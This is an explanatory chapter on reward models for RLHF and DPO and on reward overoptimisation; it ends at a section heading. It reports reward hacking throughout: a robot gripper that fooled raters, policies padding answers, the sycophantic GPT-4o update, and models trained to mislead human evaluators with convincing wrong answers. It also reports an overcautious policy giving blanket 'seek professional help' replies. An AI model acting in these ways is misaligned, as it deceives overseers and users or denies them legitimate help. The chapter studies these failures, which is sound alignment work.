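Continued feedback helps only if raters can see what is wrong. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper in front of the object, in the camera's line of sight, which made it look like a successful grasp. Raters watching from that angle preferred these clips to clips of obvious failures.

In Pong, the reward model was wrong about what a rater would prefer, but here the raters themselves were mistaken, and the model may have predicted their choices perfectly. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the error, and three reward models trained on those comparisons would probably have agreed. The 10% allowance doesn't help either, because it treats mistakes as random and these all favored the same wrong behavior. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of training,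 predicts choices the same way and warns that ignoring people's systematic biases could lead to poor estimates of what they want.

OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for raters to judge depth. OpenAI could do this because someone had noticed the trick and knew that the picture lacked depth cues.

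## Reward models for language models

The reward models of 2017 had to learn what screen images and joint positions meant from only a few thousand comparisons. A reward model for text starts with more knowledge, because developers can build it from a language model that has already learned grammar, facts and some programming.

At each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers. Its last layer, the *unembedding*, turns this list into a score for every token that could come next. To make a reward model, developers remove that layer and add one that outputs a single number:

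r(x, y) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

The h values are the network's list of numbers at the last token of the response y, and training sets the weights w. The score has to be computed from the last token's list because the list at any earlier token reflects only the text up to that point. Halfway through `average_pass`, the network has no information about what the function will return.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020) built their reward model from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. They gave it a new last layer, with random initial weights, that outputs a score, and trained it on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. This loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. After training, they chose the constant that made human-written summaries average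 0.

The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) for policies with up to 175 billion, because this saved computing power and because training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

### Prompts, responses and rankings

Developers first need prompts that resemble what users will ask. Most of Ouyang and colleagues' prompts came from customers trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website. Raters wrote the first prompts, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. The reward model's training set had 33,000 prompts, mostly requests to write something, answer a question or brainstorm.

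The next step is to sample several responses to each prompt. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, other models and the people who had written the posts. Lambert stresses that comparisons should include responses from the model in training, for the same reason as in Pong, where a reward model trained only on early clips misjudged later play.

Stiennon and colleagues' raters first wrote down what they understood from each summary before seeing the original post, which brought out ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence. Their instructions listed six qualities, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style, and gave more weight to those near the top. But the researchers also told raters that there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading one quality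 off against another, and that they would learn to do this through practice and feedback, so combining the criteria still depended on judgement.

Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine responses to the same prompt, which yields more comparisons from the same amount of reading than showing responses two at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

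With nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight of these pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass through it could use the same response in eight separate updates. The reward model overfitted: it learned its training pairs too closely and predicted new ones less well. The researchers solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaging the Bradley–Terry loss over them. The network then processed each response once and used its score for all eight pairs in a single update. This took much less computing and made the reward model more accurate on new comparisons.

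### Summaries chosen by ROUGE and by a reward model

Stiennon and colleagues trained their policies on Reddit posts, to which posters often add a short summary. Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate such summaries, the figure was 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter policy scored higher still, partly because its summaries were longer. After an adjustment for length, raters still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time.

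The study also compared the learned reward with ROUGE, the word-overlap score that had made Paulus and colleagues' summaries less readable. For each post, the researchers generated up to 2,048 summaries with the same model and kept the one with the highest score. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than selecting by the reward model, and at a much lower level of quality. The test used only selection, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning on ROUGE would have done. However, the researchers found that selection and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality when they reached the same average score under the reward model.

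ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. The table shows how often various methods agreed with a rater about which of two summaries was better.

| Method | Summaries from the imitation model | Summaries from the policy trained on feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% |

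ROUGE did no better than chance on the better summaries, and worse than choosing the longer summary. The reward model agreed with raters about as often as they agreed with each other, though the figure for raters in the last column is uncertain by about six points.

In another test, the larger reward model scored an original summary higher than a version with the people's roles swapped 97.2% of the time. Such a swap leaves most of the words unchanged, so it would hardly change the ROUGE score. But the reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

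All this took thousands of hours of raters' time. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the least reliable raters. They did this because an earlier project had produced summaries that its raters liked but its researchers thought fairly poor.

### InstructGPT and how far raters agree

InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to almost any request a customer might type. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of GPT-3, which also had 175 billion parameters, 85% of the time. They even preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3's. Reinforcement learning made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension, but mixing in some of the original next-token training greatly reduced the decline.

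With such varied requests, raters might be expected to disagree more than they did about summaries. The rates of agreement were in fact similar.

| Study | People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | raters with researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | researchers with each other | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | raters who supplied training data | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | newly hired raters | 77.3% |

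Agreement between raters limits how accurate a reward model can be, but the limit can lie above the rate of agreement. A perfect reward model always predicts the more popular choice, whereas a second rater sometimes makes the less popular one. Suppose a share m of raters makes the popular choice on every pair. Two of them then agree with probability

m² + (1 − m)²

If the same share of raters prefers the more popular response in every pair, that share must be about 84% for two raters to agree 72.6% of the time. A perfect reward model would then predict about 84% of individual choices. If raters instead all agreed on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, a perfect model would predict only 72.6%. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters like those in their training data. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether these models were almost perfect or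 more than ten points short.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people. They divided the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell from 72.4% for raters in the training groups to 69.6% for those in the held-out group. The small drop suggests that the reward model had learned preferences that most of these raters shared. But they all belonged to a team of about 40 contractors, hired through the same two companies, so the test provides little evidence about people with other backgrounds or instructions. The researchers describe the result as alignment with a specific group's stated preferences, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

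### Helpfulness and harm

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes similar work at Anthropic. Raters held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. In one set of conversations, they asked for help and picked the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which the researchers then treated as the rejected one.

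| Models that wrote the responses | Comparisons of helpfulness | Comparisons of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Initial model, keeping only responses that an early reward model scored highly | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies trained by RLHF, updated about weekly | 22,000 | none |

The researchers let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and chose raters by how well they wrote, without checking their labels. Researchers and raters agreed only about 63% of the time. The raters did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

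The reward model had a similar weakness. In one test, a user asked how American presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admitted that it didn't know and suggested a web search. In the other, it fluently explained that there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250 votes, when there are 538 electors and a candidate needs 270. The reward model strongly preferred the fluent answer. Researchers had written both responses, so the text differed from the model-written responses in the reward model's training data, but a hurried rater could make the same mistake.

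Having raters choose the more harmful response also caused trouble. At one stage, policies answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice to seek professional help. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the data, which showed the policy what to avoid but seldom how to reply well to a harmful request. Refusing was enough to get a high harmlessness score. They partly fixed this by training on more requests for help, and recommended that others ask raters to choose the better response in both kinds of conversation.

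The weekly updates worked well. Collecting comparisons on the newest policies gave the reward model examples of better responses, which early data lacked. In a controlled test with datasets of equal size, raters clearly preferred a policy trained on a mixture of old and new comparisons to one trained only on the oldest. But good responses were harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted 74% of raters' choices between the initial model's responses and 67% of those between the newest policies' responses.

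Training on conversations also made models already specialised in Python better at programming. Since the training did not target code, Bai and colleagues presume that the models improved because they followed instructions better.

### Reward minus a penalty

All three projects trained the policy on the reward model's score minus a KL penalty, though Bai and colleagues made the penalty very small. For a single response, the total is

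r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability of the response under the policy, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has made a response 2.72 times as probable as before, the logarithm is 1 and the deduction is β. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Training therefore aims for the highest value of

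expected reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from writing the same kind of response every time, and it keeps the policy's responses similar to the text the reward model was trained on. Without the penalty, a policy that is trained hard can exploit the reward model's errors.

This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

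π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange the formula to give r in terms of π* and substitute it into the objective. For one prompt, the result is

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

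Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write the clear and the convoluted version of `average_pass`, the clear version scores 1 and the convoluted one scores 0, and β is 0.5. The clear version's odds grow by a factor of exp(1/0.5) = 7.39, so the best policy writes it 7.39/8.39 = 88% of the time.

| How often the policy writes the clear version | Expected reward | KL divergence | Reward − 0.5 × KL |
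|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The result also depends on how often the reference model wrote the clear version. If it did so only 1% of the time, the same reward and penalty would raise that to about 7%.

In practice β is often far smaller. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05, at which a score gap of 1 in theory multiplies the odds by about 485 million. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary, since it usually came to less than 0.1 points. The formula gives the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion, but real training can stop well before that.

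### Skipping the separate reward model

Pairwise comparisons can't determine a constant c(x) added to every score for a prompt, but adding it doesn't change the optimal policy π*. It multiplies both exp(r/β) and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this fact to remove the reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives

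r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z(x) exactly, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from another, and the Bradley–Terry loss only uses differences. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) therefore puts the policy's own probabilities where the reward model's scores would go:

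loss = −log σ(β log(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

In the example above, training raised the probability of the clear version from 50% to 88% and lowered that of the convoluted one from 50% to 12%. With β at 0.5, the difference inside the brackets is 0.5 × (0.57 + 1.43) = 1, which is the original gap between the scores. The policy is also an *implicit* reward model, whose score for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability after training to its probability before.

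Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger when the implicit scores rank the rejected response higher. Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO makes training much simpler. The older algorithm PPO, a variant of which trained ChatGPT, uses four networks: the policy, the reward model, a frozen reference model and a network that estimates how good each token is (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook). Some later algorithms drop the fourth network, but they still generate and score new responses throughout training. DPO needs only the policy, the reference model and a fixed set of preference pairs. In the original experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as PPO at summaries and short dialogues.

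### When a separate model still helps

A DPO policy learns from responses collected beforehand. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) points out that with PPO, the policy writes new responses during training and the reward model scores them. If the policy starts writing unnecessarily long functions, the reward model can penalise them immediately, whereas DPO's fixed set of pairs may contain no similar examples.

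Developers can repeat DPO in rounds, adding new responses each time, but those responses need labels. The policy's implicit reward could be used to label them. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that the implicit reward fitted the training data about as well as a separate reward model but was less accurate on new data, especially data that differed in kind from the training data. They therefore recommend using a separate model to label the new rounds.

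This doesn't prove that DPO produces worse policies, because a policy can write well without being good at scoring other text. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) treats how well a model writes and how well it scores text as related but distinct questions.

Whether RLHF or DPO produces the better policy may depend on which is easier to learn, the reward or the policy. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), RLHF does better when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the best behaviour. DPO does better when only the reward model is limited, because it learns from the preferences directly instead of through a faulty reward model. When both are limited, the result depends on which is more flexible. Experiments supported this theory, but they used a small existing reward model as the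 "true" preference, which is a simpler test than real raters would provide.

The argument favours a separate reward model for code when readable functions are easier to recognise than to write. The evidence from large-scale use is mixed. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note reports that simpler methods such as DPO work better in many cases. They also list uses that DPO doesn't cover, such as filtering training data and choosing the best of several responses after training. For examples of reward models in industry, they cite Meta's reports on its Llama 2 and Llama 3 language models.

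### Testing reward models

The usual test of a reward model is whether it scores the better response higher. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, appeared in 2024 with 2,985 prompts, each with one good and one bad response, such as correct and faulty code. High scores soon became a poor measure of quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores tended to produce worse policies. The best models had also become very alike. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported that 16 of the top 20 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

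Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 prompts come from real conversations that earlier tests had not used. In five of its six parts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The sixth part has prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

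| Model | Average | Facts | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| INF-ORM (70 billion parameters) | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 |
| Claude Opus 4, as a judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 |

INF-ORM had scored 95.1 on the first RewardBench. Its low score for precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", shows that it is weak at judging something a short program can check perfectly. The general-purpose models in the table date from 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. None of the six parts covers code.

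Reward models that score well on RewardBench 2 also tend to do well at selecting among finished responses. The score is a less reliable guide to how well they work in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found that a trained policy can be much worse when its reward model comes from a different family of language models, so the top-ranked reward model may be a poor choice for some developers. The ranking also leaves out reward models that companies keep private.

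### Forty million preference pairs

Liu and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier public reward models mainly to their data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checking. For comparison, Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000.

People could not check tens of millions of pairs, so the work had two stages. In the first, raters labelled a small set under strict rules. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code whose correctness mattered. Language models then labelled more pairs, guided by similar examples that people had labelled. A reward model trained on the language models' labels was tested on the human-labelled pairs. Wherever it was wrong or unsure, the system fetched similar pairs for labelling, up to eight for each mistake. Eight rounds of this produced about a million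 pairs. In the second stage, the reward models and language models sorted through tens of millions more without human help.

The resulting reward models use the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9 across seven benchmarks, about the same as GPT-4o (70.4) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (70.8) used as judges. Liu and colleagues also examined several attempts to improve an older reward model by changing its loss function or design, and none beat the original on average. That comparison covers only one family of models, but it supports their view that better data mattered more than a better loss function.

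Language models produced most of the 26 million labels. Human judgement shaped these labels through the examples and tests of the first stage, so any blind spot that the raters shared with the models could have spread through the whole dataset.

Better data has not solved the problem of differing tastes. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on diverse preferences, using responses that differ in style. The best model got 69.97% of pairs right and picked the best response from a larger set 49.27% of the time.

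### Reward models that write out their reasoning

A *generative reward model* keeps the language model's ability to write. Given a prompt and two responses, it writes an analysis and then names the better response. For the two versions of `average_pass`, the analysis could work through an example and show that the convoluted function checks the total when it should check whether anybody passed. A model that outputs only a score has to produce it without writing out these steps.

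Results so far don't show that either kind is clearly better. *Skill-RM* (2026) gives scores for both kinds on RewardBench 2, on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, and on JudgeBench, which has especially difficult pairs.

| Reward model | Output | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | score only | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
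| RRM (32 billion) | reasoning, then verdict | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| RationaleRM (30 billion) | reasoning, then verdict | not given | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The Skywork model leads on two of the three tests despite its smaller size, but it also had an enormous dataset. *RRC* (2026) reports that generative reward models rank responses much better than models that output only a score when both learn from the same preference data. *RMGAP*, however, found that score-only models offered the best balance between accuracy and consistency, while the accuracy of generative models dropped sharply on creative and other writing tasks.

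The written reasons can be unreliable as well. *Judging the Justification* (2026) warns that a model may name the right winner but cite evidence that doesn't support the choice. The paper describes a remedy that uses preference pairs in which both items are judgements with the same correct verdict, and the preferred one has the better justification.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, but a generative reward model picks the better of two responses. Developers usually use the probability the model assigns to the word naming the winner as the score. *RRC* reports that generative models that rank responses much better bring only marginal gains when their output is used as a score in training. It attributes this to the mismatch between learning to compare responses and having to score them, and proposes building the reward from rankings of the policy's responses instead.

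## What happens when a policy is trained hard against a learned reward

A reward model learns from a limited sample of responses but must score whatever the policy writes. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a well-fitted Bradley–Terry model matches raters' preferences on the kinds of pairs in its data. The proof does not cover other pairs, so the model may score unfamiliar responses far too high or far too low. These errors do little harm while the policy rarely writes such responses, but training makes the overrated ones more common, as in Pong.

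If a policy is trained hard enough against a learned reward, the reward keeps rising while real quality falls. This is called *overoptimisation*, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

### Picking the best of many by a noisy score

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is *best-of-n* sampling, in which a program generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same spread. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that in such a case

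expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Here the two variances are equal, so on average half of the winner's score is error. The second and third columns of the table show what happens as n grows.

The last two columns add a rare fault in the reward model. One response in a thousand is of a kind no rater has seen, and the model scores it 10, although its true quality is −2.

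| Responses to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's score, with the fault | Winner's quality, with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.01 | −0.42 |

With ordinary noise, choosing from more responses increases the error, but quality still improves. With the fault, the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses is worse on average than one picked at random, because there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 triggers the fault, and such a response always gets the highest score. A test of the reward model would probably miss the fault, since it affects only about one pair in 500. Reinforcement learning can exploit the fault more efficiently than sampling, because each time the policy writes a response that triggers it, training makes another more likely.

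### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring this decline with human raters would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in their place. This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold model's score served as the measure of how much the policies had really improved.

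In nearly all settings the gold score first rose and then fell. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved from the reference model by

d = √KL(π, π_ref)

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The gold score R, set to 0 at the start, followed these formulas:

- best-of-n: R = d × (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β log d)

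The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, it would rise to 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses, and fall back to 0 at d = 5. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

The researchers chose these formulas because they fitted the data, so predicting new results is a better test than the fit itself. They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails for policies very close to the reference model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

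Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could go further before quality declined. More data also helped, but reward models of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons brought a large improvement, but repeating the same ones four times did not help.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it was better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and they warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward.

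### Later tests

DPO is also prone to overoptimisation, although it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model of the problem, they prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

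σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model can't raise the limit and risks overoptimisation, so developers should let K grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

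The test of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. The highest gold score grew with √log M, which fitted far better than M or √M. This growth is very slow, since √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. The pattern also held when about a third of the labels were wrong. But the test used best-of-n sampling and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, with no human raters. For the smallest reward models, plain log M fitted about equally well.

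As with RewardBench, accuracy on a fixed test can be a poor guide to how well a reward model works in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, with language models as judges and a larger judge as the gold standard. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on the fixed test than judges that answered directly. Yet policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight settings. They then lost an average of 60 Elo points by the end of training, while policies trained with the reasoning judges lost 130. Even among the reasoning judges, using an earlier version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than using a later one with 82.3%.

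The two kinds of judge also had different training, so reasoning may not be the cause. The gold standard was itself a language model that answered directly, trained on Reddit votes. When a different model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it chose those from the direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, barely more than half. In one run, 94% of the highly rated stories began with the same line, a repetition that a judge cannot detect when it sees only two stories at a time.

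### When the reward model misreads raters

In all these experiments, the gold model's preferences were correct by definition, so any error came from the smaller model's failure to learn them. In practice, the best-documented error of this kind is favoring longer responses. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained language models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences. They also trained policies with a formula that rewarded responses only for being close to a chosen length. The last two columns of the table show how simulated raters compared each policy's responses with those from before reinforcement learning.

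| Source of preferences | Average tokens before and after training | Reward gain not explained by length | Wins with the learned reward | Wins with the length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (people's choices between answers) | 100 and 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange (votes on technical answers) | 203 and 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (automatically generated preferences) | 59 and 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

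The length formula did about as well as the learned reward, perhaps partly because the simulated raters favored long answers. But picking the longest of eight responses did much worse on WebGPT and RLCD, so training with the formula must have changed more than length.

Raters in the WebGPT data favoured longer answers only slightly, choosing them in 55.7% of comparisons, but training more than doubled the length of the policy's answers. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the reward model, which could barely separate most pairs. Its confident predictions, including many wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. A policy can therefore earn reward by padding its answers.

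### When raters prefer the worse answer

A reward model can also predict raters' choices perfectly and still reward the wrong thing when the raters are fooled, as with the gripper that only seemed to hold an object. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study, because the study treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition.

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them when it shouldn't. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) cites earlier research that found some forms of sycophancy grow stronger after RLHF, perhaps because people tend to prefer responses that support their views.

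The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The update had made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The checks before release didn't stop the update, because the usual tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI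 had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response.

The thumbs ratings came from ordinary users judging single responses, not trained raters comparing two, so this case is weaker evidence about preference pairs. It still shows that people can approve of worse responses, and that collecting more ratings from the same kind of people won't reveal the mistake.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. The models answered questions about a long text and wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely changed how often the responses were correct.

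| Task and reward used in training | Rise in people's approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong responses people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

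For the programming result, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between people). The wrong programs also became more complex and harder to read after training, though the students spent slightly longer on them.

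These results need a large qualification. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task never saw the text. The policy saw so little of it that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. A policy that can't learn to be right can still learn to sound right. When the researchers supplied the full text, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared.

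They repeated only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. In a further test, they cut the text again but kept the newer model. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, but the reward hacking did not return, so missing text can't be the whole explanation. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead and question only how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF. I would not take the percentages in the table as typical. The experiments better support the narrower claim that training can raise approval without raising accuracy when the source of the reward can't check an answer.

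### Remedies and their limits

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. Policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score at any given distance from the reference model, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, the average WebGPT answer fell from 230 tokens to 120, but simulated raters preferred the new answers to those from ordinary training only 45% of the time.

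A weak penalty can also work better. Raychev and colleagues varied the corresponding setting in DPO and got the highest gold ratings with the weakest tie to the reference model that they tried. The right strength therefore depends on how far the reward model can be trusted, and developers have to find it by checking quality separately. If the reward rises while quality falls, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises going back to the last good version of the policy and making the penalty two to three times as strong.

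Averaging several reward models, as in the 2017 experiments, reduces only the errors they don't share. In the example with bell curves, averaging four models with independent errors would cut the variance of the error to a quarter, and true quality would then account for 80% of the winner's score instead of 50%. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of such ensembles. Coste and colleagues report that ensembles help to reduce overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues say in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

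**Fresh comparisons** during training show the reward model what the policy has started to do, which is what the Pong player's reward model lacked. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers split the same total distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score should rise by

β × d × log k

Four rounds would add about 1.39 × βd. The estimate assumes α and β stay the same in every round, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. New comparisons also can't correct a preference the raters hold, such as a liking for flattery.

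Known answers can help on tasks that have them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model with a reward based on a language-model judge's answers to questions about the model's work. After long training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Giving the judge the true answer for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented the collapse.

Corrections for length have had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data so that longer responses did not win more often than shorter ones. With the Stack Exchange data, the policy wrote shorter answers than it had before reinforcement learning, and simulated raters preferred them to answers from ordinary training 57% of the time. With WebGPT, the same correction reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. With RLCD, the reward model still strongly favoured length. Deducting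 reward for length made training fail on two of the three datasets. In the 2024 study of overoptimisation, a length correction did not relieve overoptimisation in DPO and similar methods, and might even make it worse.

**Better-informed raters** are the only remedy here that addresses the raters' own mistakes. Chandna and colleagues' experiment with restored text suggests that better information helps, although the judge was a reward model, not a person. Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness, and these became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. For tasks without an answer key, the paper lists several ways to help raters, including breaking a task into parts, generating test cases and having a language model criticise the response, but notes that researchers have seldom tested these aids on subtle, misleading errors.

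### Where learned and hand-written rewards fail

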